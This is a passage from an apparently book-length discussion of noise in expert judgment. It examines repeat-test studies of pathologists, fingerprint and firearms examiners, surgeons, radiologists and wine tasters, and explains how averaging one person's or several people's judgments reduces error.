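It would be easy to conclude that the pathologists had almost no lasting differences in level, but a factor based on three tumours is too rough for that. It includes the pathologist's average pattern error on those tumours, whether stable or passing, and the correction transfers this error to every reading. In terms of variance:

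variance after correction ≈ pattern noise² + pattern noise² / 3

Before the correction, the variance is level noise² + pattern noise². The correction leaves the total variance unchanged if level noise accounts for a quarter of it. A reduction of about 15 percent means that level noise accounts for roughly 36 percent of the original variance and pattern noise for 64 percent. A correction based on thirty tumours might have removed most of the level noise, but even a perfect correction would have left the pattern noise, which is nearly two thirds of the variance.

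Varga and colleagues also looked for a lasting cause of the disagreement. Some pathologists counted only dark nuclei as stained, and others included pale ones. But the number of nuclei a pathologist counted as stained on a set of test photographs was not significantly correlated with the percentages they reported for the tumours. Defining the area of the tumour to count also made little difference.

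Self-agreement between the two rounds was very poor, with kappas between 0.00 and 0.35. If a pathologist gave a tumour a middle score in the first round, the chance that they did so again in the second was between 5 in 15 and 9 in 15, depending on the method, compared with 5 in 15 for guessing. But the pathologists had discussed the first results with one another, and before the second round they received new instructions on where to count and a picture showing which nuclei to include. Their changed answers therefore reflect new criteria as well as temporary variation, so the comparison gives only an upper limit on occasion noise, the temporary part of the pattern noise.

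The choice of tumours also made a low kappa almost inevitable. In the second round, the group's averages for the three original tumours were all between about 11 and 16 percent, so the tumours hardly differed. The cut-offs for the three scores were 8 and 15 percent, so close to these averages that a small change in an estimate could change the score. In an earlier part of the study, five pathologists read ten tumours of low, middle and high grade, with kappas of 0.56 to 0.72. When Varga and colleagues analysed only the five middle-grade tumours from the same readings, the kappas fell to between 0.17 and 0.49.

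The pathologists in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* had a similar task and changed far fewer of their results. This doesn't show that PD-L1 is that much easier to judge than Ki-67, because they were in the middle of a training course, had only a day to forget their first answers, and scored samples that were mostly clearly above or below the cut-off. Their changes at the 1 percent cut-off went more often from positive to negative (107) than from negative to positive (73), which may mean that the course was still shifting their criteria.

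## Repeat tests of fingerprint examiners, surgeons and other experts

In the repeat tests of American pathologists, temporary causes accounted for about three quarters of the disagreement over skin and breast biopsies. Fingerprint examiners have taken a test of similar quality. Its one advantage over the biopsy studies is that its figures for self-agreement and for agreement between examiners come from mostly the same people.

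### Fingerprints, seven months apart

A latent print examiner compares a latent, the partial print that someone left at a crime scene, with a clear print from a known person. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints on a computer. About seven months later, 72 of them each judged 25 of their earlier pairs again, from a total pool of 744. Nobody told them that they had seen the prints before, or how they had done the first time.

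For each pair, the examiner first decided whether the latent had enough detail to support an identification. Unless the latent was useless, the examiner then compared the two prints and answered "identification" (same finger), "exclusion" (different fingers) or "inconclusive". The researchers knew the source of every print, so they could count false identifications, which tie a latent to the wrong person, and false exclusions, which clear the person who left it.

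| First decision | Same examiner repeated it | Another examiner reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent can, or can't, support an identification | 90% | 84% |
| Correct identification | 89% | 87% |
| Correct exclusion | 91% | 80% |
| False exclusion | 30% | 19% |
| False identification | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

The first three rates in the right-hand column come from *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020), which looks back on the 2012 results. The 87 percent for identifications is probably too high to compare with the 89 percent. In the 2012 paper, a second examiner reproduced 85 percent of the identifications that the first had rated as easy or of medium difficulty, but only 55 percent of the difficult ones. Examiners repeated 92 percent of their own easier identifications and 69 percent of their difficult ones. Occasion noise therefore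 accounts for about half of the disagreement over the easier identifications (8 / 15) and about two thirds over the difficult ones (31 / 45). For exclusions, its share rises from 52 to 60 percent.

Comparing all answers to a set of pairs avoids conditioning on the first decision. On pairs from different fingers, examiners changed their answers 14 percent of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated this to be about 70 percent of the rate at which two examiners disagreed. Sampling error in the 645 repeats alone could place that share anywhere from 57 to 84 percent.

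For pairs from the same finger, the published self-agreement rate of 90 percent leaves out pairs the examiner had wrongly excluded the first time. These made up 6.3 percent of same-finger pairs in the first test, and examiners repeated only 30 percent of those answers. Including them in proportion gives a self-agreement rate of 0.937 × 90.3 + 0.063 × 30.1 = 86.5 percent, so examiners changed about 13.5 percent of their answers. Disagreements involving a false exclusion made up 9.6 percent of comparisons between examiners and half of all disagreements, so two examiners disagreed about 19 percent of the time. The occasion share is again about 70 percent.

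During the study's first test, examiners judged the same latent twice in 900 instances, typically a week apart. They changed their minds about whether it could support an identification in 7.8 percent of these repeats, compared with 10.3 percent after seven months. Memory may have lowered the first figure and drift may have raised the second, but most of the inconsistency appeared within days. For the 197 latents that examiners had disagreed about, the occasion share was 67 percent after seven months (16.7 / 24.8). If reversals on those latents were lower by the same proportion at the short interval, the share would be about half. The true share probably lies between the two.

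These rates come from a deliberately hard test. The researchers found the different-finger pairs by searching a database of 580 million fingers for close matches. The examiners also couldn't return to an earlier answer, although they can in casework, where a second examiner often checks the result.

### What a repeated error reveals

Examiners wrongly excluded 6 percent of all same-finger pairs. When one examiner had wrongly excluded a pair, a different examiner did the same 19 percent of the time, because some pairs are easier to get wrong. The original examiner repeated the error 30 percent of the time (68 of 226 errors). That rate lies between the 6 percent expected if the errors were slips that could have happened on any pair and the 100 percent expected if they all came from settled misreadings.

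The rise from 6 to 19 percent therefore comes from the prints, and the rise from 19 to 30 percent from something lasting in the examiner. Examiners did not repeat the other 70 percent of the errors: 97 became "inconclusive" and 47 became correct identifications. Passing causes account for about 86 percent of the disagreement (69.9 / 80.8). Ulery and colleagues report that another 42 examiners, retested after about three months, repeated 29 of 105 false exclusions, or 28 percent. That is close to the 30 percent repeated after seven months, which suggests that memory had little influence.

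The variation that persists on repeat tests depends partly on the examiner. False exclusions came disproportionately from examiners who made many of them, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be less prone to the error than the examiner who had just made it. Examiners' ratings of difficulty did not predict which false exclusions would recur.

The researchers could retest four of the six false identifications from the first test. None recurred; two became exclusions and two became "inconclusive". Four cases are too few to show that false identifications are purely slips. If they recurred as often as false exclusions did (about 30 percent), four retests would produce no repeats about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Even a recurrence rate of 53 percent would produce none about one time in twenty.

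The researchers originally suggested that an independent second examiner would have caught the false identifications, since no two examiners had made the same one. Hicklin and colleagues later withdrew that as a blanket statement, because across three studies there were four pairs of prints on which more than one examiner made a false identification. In their newest study, one examiner made six of the ten false identifications. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because this examiner compared the prints in detail and took notably longer than others.

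### Personal thresholds

The newest study recorded the eye movements of 121 examiners as they compared prints, many of them chosen because earlier examiners had disagreed about them. However, its main evidence on lasting differences comes from a new analysis of the original test with 169 examiners.

Hicklin and colleagues calculated the share of examiners who thought that each latent print could support an identification, and used it as a measure of how much useful detail the print contained. They also calculated how often each examiner said yes, which varied widely. They then tried to predict individual answers, leaving out prints on which everyone agreed. Predicting that an examiner would side with the majority was wrong 19 percent of the time. Taking the examiner's own rate of saying yes into account reduced this to 14 percent. The same step reduced wrong predictions from 20 to 15 percent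 for exclusions, but only from 20 to 18 percent for identifications.

Hicklin and colleagues interpret the differences as personal thresholds for how much detail an examiner requires before committing to an answer. Examiners may not be aware of their own thresholds. Because each examiner's threshold recurs from case to case, it is part of the stable disagreement between examiners.

The researchers next checked whether thresholds and wavering on borderline cases were enough to explain the reversals. Their model gives each examiner a probability of accepting each latent print. An examiner with a 90 percent probability, for example, should reverse the decision in 18 percent of repeats. Across 1,377 repeated judgments, the reversal rates nearly matched the predictions.

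This match limits how much pattern noise can come from examiners' stable personal reactions to particular latents, because the model includes the latent and the examiner but no interaction between them. Suppose the model gave each examiner in a group a 50 percent chance of accepting a certain latent, but half of them would always accept it and the other half would always reject it. The model would predict reversals in half of the repeats, and there would be none. Reversals occurred about as often as predicted, so few examiners can have had strong fixed reactions to particular latents apart from their general strictness. Differences in strictness, like any differences in thresholds, still produce some pattern noise in yes-or-no answers. The check is much weaker for identifications and exclusions, for which Hicklin and colleagues had far fewer repeats.

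Examiners who reach definite answers more often than their colleagues may be more skilled or less cautious, and a repeat test would not distinguish the two. One examiner identified 69 percent of same-finger pairs and correctly excluded 95 percent of different-finger pairs, while colleagues judging the same pairs managed 41 and 59 percent. This examiner also made slightly fewer false exclusions (6 percent against 8). Another examiner also reached definite answers more often than colleagues, but wrongly excluded 33 percent of same-finger pairs, against their 5.5 percent. Both examiners differ consistently from the group, but only the known sources of the prints show that the first is probably more skilled and the second more reckless.

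### Bullets and the inconclusive answer

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether one gun fired them. Between 2016 and 2020 the FBI paid for a large test by Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre in Iowa. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) describes its design. Over two years, examiners received up to six mailings, each with 15 sets of bullets and 15 of cartridge cases. Each set held two items from one gun and a third that might or might not have come from it. The examiners sent everything back, so the laboratory could issue the same packet to another examiner, or to the same one with at least one other mailing in between. The invitation letter mentioned that the study would measure repeatability, so participants could guess that some sets would return,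 but not which ones.

Reusing the actual bullets matters because differences between examiners could otherwise come from the bullets. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a laboratory that bought two sets of a commercial proficiency test. The bullets in both sets came from the same guns, but one set had clear marks and the other did not.

The Ames examiners could answer "identification", "elimination", "unsuitable" or one of three kinds of "inconclusive" (leaning towards identification, leaning towards elimination, or neither). The results for bullets depend heavily on how one counts the three inconclusive answers.

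| Bullets and scoring | Disagreement with self | Disagreement with another examiner | Occasion share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun, all six answers separate | 21.0% | 32.2% | 65% |
| Same gun, inconclusives merged | 16.6% | 27.6% | 60% |
| Same gun, leaning answers merged with the conclusion they lean towards | 14.5% | 22.6% | 64% |
| Different guns, all six answers separate | 35.3% | 69.1% | 51% |
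| Different guns, inconclusives merged | 16.4% | 45.4% | 36% |
| Different guns, leaning answers merged with the conclusion they lean towards | 28.7% | 51.0% | 56% |

For bullets from the same gun, the occasion share is a little lower than for fingerprints. For bullets from different guns, it can be as low as 36 percent, so up to nearly two thirds of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between examiners. Examiners answered "inconclusive" for about 63 percent of these sets and "elimination" for about 35 percent. Two people choosing at random with those frequencies would disagree about 48 percent of the time, barely more than the examiners' 45 percent. So the answer a set received depended largely on who examined it.

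Differing laboratory rules are a plausible reason. Dorfman and Valliant note that some laboratories and examiners allow an elimination only when the bullets differ in class characteristics (features such as calibre that all guns of one model share). The test used guns of the same brand and model, so an examiner who follows that rule should answer "inconclusive" for nearly every set from different guns. If 35 percent of examiners eliminated every such set and the other 65 percent called every one inconclusive, two examiners would disagree 45.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.35 × 0.65), but no examiner would change their answer on a repeat reading. This disagreement would be level noise, which a common rule could remove.

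The actual pattern is mixed, because examiners reversed some of their own decisions. Separating level noise from stable pattern noise would require each examiner's answers. Albright and Scurich (2024) report in *A call for open science in forensics* that those holding the data opposed releasing it for three years, while prosecutors used summary statistics from it in court.

The FBI's own account is more favourable. Monson, Smith and Peters (2023), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners*, average the results for bullets and cartridge cases. Examiners repeated 78.3 percent of their answers for items from the same gun and 64.5 percent for items from different guns. Different examiners agreed on 67.3 percent of answers for same-gun items and 36.5 percent for different-gun items. Monson and colleagues stress that agreement consistently exceeded chance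 and that many of the conflicts were between a definite answer and an inconclusive one. They call the decisions reliable in the sense that examiners seldom match items from different guns or rule out a match between items from the same gun.

Dorfman and Valliant object that beating chance is a trivial standard, and even Jacob Cohen, who invented kappa, thought people should expect much more. They give the example of an observer who sees 80 percent of coloured flashes clearly and guesses the rest. This observer's kappa is 0.79, just below the 0.80 that they think courts should demand, and only a few of the Ames examiners exceeded that. The choice of 0.80 is arbitrary, but they are right that the original argument is weak. For bullets from different guns, a quarter of the examiners changed their answer on about half or more of their repeats.

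### Counting the inconclusives

Black-box studies test examiners' answers without looking at how they reach them. These studies usually report an error rate, but inconclusive answers make that rate hard to define. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) notes that researchers almost always score inconclusives as correct. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) describes a dispute in which some statisticians and psychologists regard inconclusives as potential errors and others would exclude them from the calculation. Albright and Scurich point out that more than 40 percent of the answers in the Ames test were inconclusive. In their view, low error rates therefore show mainly that examiners do well on the comparisons they find easy enough to decide.

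In the first readings of the repeat data, examiners made 19 false identifications on 1,855 sets from different guns. That is 1.0 percent of all answers but 2.9 percent of the 659 definite ones.

A repeat test can be scored without deciding whether "inconclusive" is an error, because it measures only whether the second answer matches the first. It also detects changes of answer that the usual scoring misses. On 246 of those 1,855 sets, an examiner switched between "elimination" and some kind of "inconclusive". An error rate that accepts both answers as correct would count no errors in them. Whether the switch matters depends on the case, but a suspect whose gun an examiner has eliminated is in a better position than one whose gun remains a possible source.

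Only 2 of the 19 false identifications (11 percent) recurred at the second reading. This is better evidence than the four fingerprint errors, and it also suggests that most false identifications do not recur, though the true rate of recurrence could be anywhere from 1 to 33 percent. A rate of 11 percent is still about ten times the overall rate of false identifications, so these errors are not spread evenly over all sets and examiners.

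Of the 250 examiners who signed up, 173 returned the first mailing and 105 stayed long enough to judge sets twice. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* explains that researchers usually draw the repeat stage from a subset of the original volunteers. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological problems in every black-box study of forensic firearm comparisons*, make the same criticism of the whole literature. If the less consistent examiners dropped out, the Ames figures understate self-disagreement.

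### Whether to operate

The surgeon Ira Rutkow and colleagues sent surgeons written cases, asked whether to operate, and later asked about the same cases again. In their review of noise in medicine, Dlugos and colleagues report the results for 19 test cases in bands.

| Surgeons who reversed their answer | Test cases | Agreement among surgeons | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2 | Over 90% | 5 |
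| 10–19% | 5 | 80–89% | 3 |
| 20–29% | 8 | 70–79% | 3 |
| 30–39% | 3 | 60–69% | 6 |
| Over 40% | 1 | 50–59% | 2 |

If we take the middle of each band, surgeons reversed themselves on about 23 percent of the answers. The agreement figures most likely give the share of surgeons who chose the more popular answer. If so, two randomly chosen surgeons would disagree 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 45.5 percent of the time on a case with 65 percent agreement, and about 32 percent of the time on average over the 19 cases. The occasion share would then be 23 / 32, or about 70 percent.

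That figure is close to the one for fingerprints, but the bands are too wide to support it firmly. The share could be anywhere from half to all of the noise, depending on where the cases lie within the bands. It would also be nearly all if the published agreement is the rate at which pairs of surgeons agreed. Surgical opinion may also have changed between the two surveys, and the summary does not show whether the reversals went mostly in one direction.

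The 19 cases were also the contentious ones. In eight of the nine control cases that Rutkow's team included, more than 95 percent of the surgeons agreed. Two surgeons picked at random would disagree on those eight at most about 10 percent of the time, so surgeons could not on average have reversed themselves more often than that.

Dlugos and colleagues classed three studies as showing occasion noise, but by their account only Rutkow's gave doctors the same cases twice. Another observed obstetrics and gynaecology trainees making decisions during an operation while the researchers distracted them. That experiment can show that distraction changes decisions, but it doesn't measure how much of the disagreement between doctors comes from temporary causes.

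### The cases that divide experts

Radiologists show the same link between disagreeing with one another and disagreeing with themselves. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, analysed two datasets in which diagnosticians judged the same mammograms, or the same images of the lower spine, twice. The more the experts disagreed about an image at first, the less confident they were, although none knew what the others had said, and the more likely they were to change their own answer months later.

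Litvinova and colleagues found that individual radiologists changed their answers most often on the images that split the group evenly. This shows that passing causes contribute to the disagreement over difficult images, because radiologists with a fixed opinion of every image would never change an answer, however divided the group was. The finding does not show how much passing causes contribute. The same pattern would appear if every radiologist had the same chance of calling a given image abnormal, or if some were also consistently stricter than others. Differences in strictness matter most on images near the threshold, where individuals also waver most.

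The same relationship appears in the fingerprint data. The examiners were unanimous about whether to make an identification on 257 of the 389 same-finger pairs, and at least one examiner later changed the decision on only 2 of these. At least one changed it on 44 of the other 132 pairs. An organisation that can't afford a repeat test can therefore use disagreement between its experts to find the cases on which individual experts are probably inconsistent.

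### Wine and software

Wine tasters can be retested unusually quickly because they can't see which glasses hold the same wine. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition*, Robert Hodgson (2008) gave panels of four tasters about thirty glasses each in one sitting, including three from the same bottle. Only about a tenth of the tasters kept all three scores within a single medal group. Another tenth sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold.

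Because the tasters drank all three glasses in one sitting, the results leave out session noise, but they include the effect of whatever each taster drank just before, which differed from glass to glass. The figures measure how consistent each taster was, not how often tasters agreed with each other, so they can't show whether two tasters who give different medals have different tastes.

Software developers are also inconsistent when they estimate how long a job will take. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) had seven professionals estimate sixty tasks over three months, including six tasks that they estimated twice. Jason Collins reports in a blog post about noise that the two estimates typically differed by 71 percent and had a correlation of 0.7. If that percentage is relative to the average of the two estimates, a developer who first said 100 hours might say 210 the next time.

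The correlation can be as high as 0.7 despite such large gaps because tasks can differ far more in size. A developer who doubles an estimate for a ten-hour job still ranks it well below a 300-hour one. By the ceiling formula, the estimates of two developers with self-correlations of 0.7 could correlate with each other at no more than 0.7, even if the developers agreed completely in the long run.

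The same post describes audits that Kahneman and three co-authors ran at two financial companies. Different employees' answers to the same problem differed by 48 percent on average at one company and 60 percent at the other. The developers and the financial staff judged different things, so comparing these figures with the developers' 71 percent does not show that people disagree with themselves more than with one another.

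### Comparing the fields

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies of test-retest reliability, the correlation or agreement between an expert's first and second answers, in professional judgment. The studies came mainly from four areas: medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management, and business. Average reliability differed between areas, and also between tests that repeated cases to check internal consistency and tests of stability over time. Researchers in different fields preferred different designs, so a profession may look inconsistent only because its studies left a longer gap between readings. Ashton found the studies so uneven in design and quality that he called knowledge of this basic property "quite meager".

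The later studies can be compared somewhat more reliably, though they still use different scales and cases of different difficulty. The table adds the skin biopsy results and, for bullets, uses the scoring that merges the inconclusive answers.

| Field | Interval | Hidden repeats | Agreement with self | Agreement between raters | Occasion share of system noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, different fingers | About 7 months | Yes | 86% | 80% | About 70% |
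| Fingerprints, same finger | About 7 months | Yes | About 87% | About 81% | About 70% |
| Bullets, same gun | Within 2 years | Partly | 83% | 72% | 60% |
| Bullets, different guns | Within 2 years | Partly | 84% | 55% | 36% |
| Skin biopsies | 8 months or more | Yes | 67% | 55% | 73% |
| Surgery, disputed cases | Later survey | Unclear | About 77% | About 68% | Half to all |
| Wine | One sitting | Yes | A tenth of tasters stayed in one medal group | No matching figure | No estimate |
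| Software estimates | Within 3 months | Unclear | Correlation 0.7 | No matching figure | No estimate |

The fingerprint, bullet and biopsy studies let us separate the temporary and lasting parts of system noise, because each measured how well experts agreed with themselves and with each other on the same sort of cases. The surgical figures allow only a rough separation, and the wine and software figures allow none.

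None of the published figures divides lasting disagreement exactly into level noise and stable pattern noise. The fingerprint analysis comes closest. It suggests that differences in strictness, a form of level noise, account for most of the lasting disagreement over whether a latent print is usable. The laboratory rules on eliminations suggest something similar for bullets. If that is right, stable pattern noise in these two fields is smaller than the lasting share in the table, and occasion noise makes up more of the pattern noise than the last column implies.

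Self-agreement also varies less than the share of disagreement due to passing causes. Examiners agreed with themselves almost equally often on bullets from the same gun and from different guns (83 and 84 percent), but passing causes explain 60 percent of the disagreement in one case and 36 percent in the other, because examiners disagreed with each other more often in the second. A laboratory that tested only its examiners' self-consistency would have seen no real difference between the two tasks, although a common rule for eliminations might greatly reduce the disagreement in one of them.

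## What self-consistency says about accuracy and about combining judgments

A doctor who estimates a 6-day stay for every patient has no occasion noise, because the estimates never change, but they are useless for planning beds. Experts can also repeat particular mistakes. Fingerprint examiners repeated 30 percent of their false exclusions after seven months. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the extreme case of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and human behaviour but whose predictions bear no relation to what people do.

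Inconsistency lowers accuracy wherever a case has one right answer, because two different answers can't both be right. If a rater's two readings differ on a share d of the cases, at least d / 2 of all the readings are wrong. The American pathologists who reread skin biopsies changed the class of 33 percent of the slides. If each slide belongs in one class, at least 16.5 percent of their readings were wrong. Calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing the correct classes. The true figure is higher, since it also includes errors that the pathologists repeated.

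### The ceiling on accuracy

For numerical judgments, the limit applies to the correlation with the truth. It follows from the formula for two raters, with the true values y in place of the second rater and a self-correlation of 1, because the truth contains no passing errors. If r_xx is the rater's self-correlation and ρ is the correlation between the rater's long-run averages and the truth, then

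r_xy = ρ × √r_xx

and since ρ can't exceed 1,

r_xy ≤ √r_xx

Kahneman and his co-authors gave a self-correlation of 0.61 for pathologists. Those pathologists' ratings could therefore correlate with the true severity of the disease at no more than 0.78, the square root of 0.61.

A pathologist's ratings would reach the accuracy ceiling of 0.78 only if the pathologist's long-run views followed severity perfectly. If those views correlate with severity at only 0.5, the ratings correlate with it at 0.39. Raising the self-correlation to 0.81 would raise the ceiling to 0.90 but accuracy only to 0.45. The astrologer's ρ is zero, so greater consistency would not improve the astrologer's accuracy.

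Memory of the first answers makes the calculated ceiling too high, and drift usually makes it too low.

### Rating experts without an answer key

Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a way to identify experts in fields that have no answers to check against. They argued that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index divides the first property by the second:

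index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is usually measured as the mean square between a rater's averages for different cases, and inconsistency as the mean square between repeated judgments of the same case. Suppose Doctor J estimates three patients' stays twice, giving 3 and 5 days, 5 and 7, and 7 and 9. The averages are 4, 6 and 8, and their squared distances from 6 add up to 8. Multiplying by 2 for the two readings and dividing by 2 (one fewer than the number of patients) gives a discrimination of 8. Half the squared difference between readings is 2 for every patient, so inconsistency is 2. J's index is discrimination divided by inconsistency, or 8 / 2 = 4. A doctor whose estimates vary at random around 6 days for every patient would score about 1, so a doctor can't get a high score just by giving everyone about the same estimate.

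With two readings per case, the index is a self-correlation on a different scale:

index = (1 + r_xx) / (1 − r_xx)

Here r_xx is the intraclass correlation, and J's index of 4 corresponds to 0.6. When raters judge the same cases, the index ranks them in the same order as their self-correlations do, and it misses the same errors. If J added ten days to every estimate, the index would still be 4. Worse, a rater's lasting reactions to particular cases usually widen the gaps between the rater's average judgments of different cases, so the index tends to count stable pattern noise as discrimination. It could rank a judge with an eccentric but settled view of fraud above a more orthodox colleague.

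Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) accept in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that a high index doesn't guarantee correct judgments, and that a rater who consistently responds to something irrelevant can still score high. They advise analysts to choose a measure that captures the most important part of the task, but that choice requires some of the outside knowledge that the index was meant to replace.

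Two tests of the index used tasks with known answers. Twenty students did sums and multiplications in their heads under time pressure, with each problem appearing twice, and twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from nine places. The ranking by index correlated with the ranking by accuracy at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to 0.75 for arithmetic and from about 0.2 to 0.9 for golf. Each person's distance from the group's average answer, a simpler measure that doesn't require the right answers, matched accuracy better in both tasks (0.70 and 0.89), but it would fail if the whole group shared an error.

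The spread of the cases also affects the index. One of the best students had an index of 16.8 on sums of two-digit numbers and 15.6 on products of three-digit numbers, although the average error rose from 0.06 to 251. The products differed by hundreds of thousands, so even the larger errors were small compared with the differences between problems. Weiss and colleagues therefore require all candidates to face essentially the same conditions. A high index is weak evidence of a rater's skill, although a low one is good evidence against it.

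### One rater twice or two raters once

Suppose n raters each judge a case m times, and an organisation uses the mean of all the answers. A rater's level and lasting reaction to the case are the same in all m judgments, so they average out only across the n raters. The passing errors are different in all n × m judgments. The noise that remains is

noise² of the mean = (level noise² + stable pattern noise²) / n + occasion noise² / (n × m)

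The table compares two professions, with system noise squared set at 100 in both. Occasion noise makes up 70 percent of that total in the first profession, close to the share for fingerprint examiners and for pathologists reading skin biopsies, and 20 percent in the second.

| Judgments averaged | Noise² left if occasion share is 70% | Noise² left if occasion share is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 100 | 100 |
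| One rater, twice | 65 | 90 |
| One rater, four times | 47.5 | 85 |
| One rater, any number of times | at least 30 | at least 80 |
| Two raters, once each | 50 | 50 |
| Two raters, twice each | 32.5 | 45 |
| Four raters, once each | 25 | 25 |

Even in the first profession, where most of the noise is occasion noise, adding a second rater is better than having the same rater read the case again. One rater needs four readings to do better than two raters who each read the case once. In the second profession, one rater cannot do better than two raters with any number of readings. For a fixed number of judgments, using more raters is always at least as good as asking the same ones again. Rereading is useful when a colleague is too expensive or nobody else knows the patient.

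The formula assumes that the raters are independent draws from the profession. Two pathologists from the same hospital may have learned the same habits from the same teacher, and their average keeps whatever they share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the variance of an average of k judgments, each with variance σ², whose errors correlate at ρ:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / k]

If the lasting errors of twelve evaluators correlate at 0.9, averaging all twelve reduces those errors only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that the whole profession shares.

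### Asking oneself again

Psychologists have tested the rows for a single rater by averaging repeated estimates from the same person. In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked 428 people eight general knowledge questions with numerical answers, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either at once or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. It was as good as averaging guesses from 1.11 different people when the second guess was immediate, and from 1.32 people after three weeks. Using a second person's guess instead would have brought the figure to 2. Arbuzov calculates that occasion noise made up at least 20 percent of each person's own error in the immediate group and at least 49 percent in the three-week group.

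Van Dolder and van den Assem had much more data for *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018). In each of three years, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess the number of objects in a giant champagne glass and shared €100,000 among those who came closest. Visitors made about 1.2 million guesses, and around 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. Because the guesses ranged so widely, van Dolder and van den Assem analysed the logarithms.

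In 2013 the mean squared error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. Players improved with practice, so the researchers also shuffled the order of each player's guesses to isolate the effect of averaging. After shuffling, the average of five guesses from one player was about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.4 people. Ten guesses were equivalent to between 1.43 and 1.49 people, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to between 1.46 and 1.57. Most of the gain had come by the fifth guess. This is consistent with the formula, in which averaging two judgments removes half of the occasion variance, five removes 80 percent and ten removes 90 percent.

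An upper limit of around 1.5 people implies that occasion noise was about a third of the noise in the guesses. The rest was stable over time, but each year's competition had only one container, so the data can't show whether a player who guessed high would do so with any container or only with that one. Averaging across people also has limits, since the geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses in 2015 was 86 percent too high.

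Matching faces to photographs is closer to professional work, since passport officers do it. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, asked 113 people whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person, and repeated the whole test twice in the same session. Participants answered on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same".

| | Correct decisions |
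|---|---|
| One person, first answer | 81.8% |
| Average of one person's three answers | 84.0% |
| Average of three people's answers | 88.5% |

One person's answers in different rounds correlated at about 0.7, and different people's answers at 0.54, so temporary causes accounted for roughly two thirds of the pattern noise. By the formula, averaging one person's three answers should remove about 43 percent of the pattern variance, and averaging three people's answers should remove 67 percent. On a measure of how well people separated matching from non-matching pairs, regardless of their threshold for saying "same", the gains were 7.0 and 10.9 percent, nearly the same ratio. That measure isn't proportional to noise, so the match may be partly luck. The gap in correct decisions is wider, probably because people differ in how readily they say "same", and these tendencies partly cancel out across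 three people but not across one person's three answers.

### Why the gain is smaller than the formula says

The formula assumes that a rater's passing errors are independent from one reading to the next. Readings close together share a mood, a line of reasoning or a memory of the first answer. If the passing errors correlate at ρ, averaging m readings leaves

occasion noise² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / m]

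With an occasion share of 70 percent and a ρ of 0.5, averaging in a second reading reduces the total from 100 to 82.5, whereas it would fall to 65 if ρ were 0. Even averaging unlimited readings can't reduce it below 65 when ρ is 0.5.

In the casino guesses, this dependence faded with time. A player's simultaneous guesses correlated at more than 0.8, and guesses several weeks apart at about 0.5. Averaging two simultaneous guesses cut the squared error by 16 to 18 percent, compared with about 30 percent for guesses more than five weeks apart. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that the part of the dependence that fades halves about every eight days. With unlimited delay, averaging one player's guesses would be as accurate as averaging guesses from 1.75 to 1.99 people, which implies an occasion share of 43 to 50 percent instead of a third. The players chose when to guess again and could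 talk to others in the meantime, so the delay may not explain all of the difference.

Other evidence on delay is mixed. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014), a preregistered replication of the general knowledge experiment, did not find the benefit of waiting. In a second experiment by Carragher and Hancock, 83 people took the face test once a week for three weeks. Each person's answers from different weeks correlated at 0.65 to 0.68, only slightly lower than within one session, and the gain from averaging was about the same.

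An organisation should therefore estimate occasion noise with a repeat test that has the same interval as the planned rereading. A laboratory that measures it over eight months but has pathologists reread slides the same afternoon will overestimate how much the rereading helps.

People can try to make their second answer differ from their first instead of waiting. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half then estimated again. The other half, with their first answers in front of them, had to assume those answers were wrong, think of reasons why, and give a new estimate. Averaging the two answers reduced the typical error by 0.3 percentage points for the students who repeated the task and 4.1 points for those who questioned their first answers. Averaging the first answers of two different students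 reduced it by 7.1 points.

White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying accuracy improvement in sets of pooled judgments* (2013) and found that the advantage of arguing against oneself disappeared under a different measure of accuracy. The original measure was sensitive to repeated answers, and the students who simply repeated the task gave the same date twice in 20 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for those who argued against themselves. Herzog and Hertwig replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), defending their measure but agreeing that the advantage depends on the choice of measure. So it is doubtful that the technique adds much to simply asking again.

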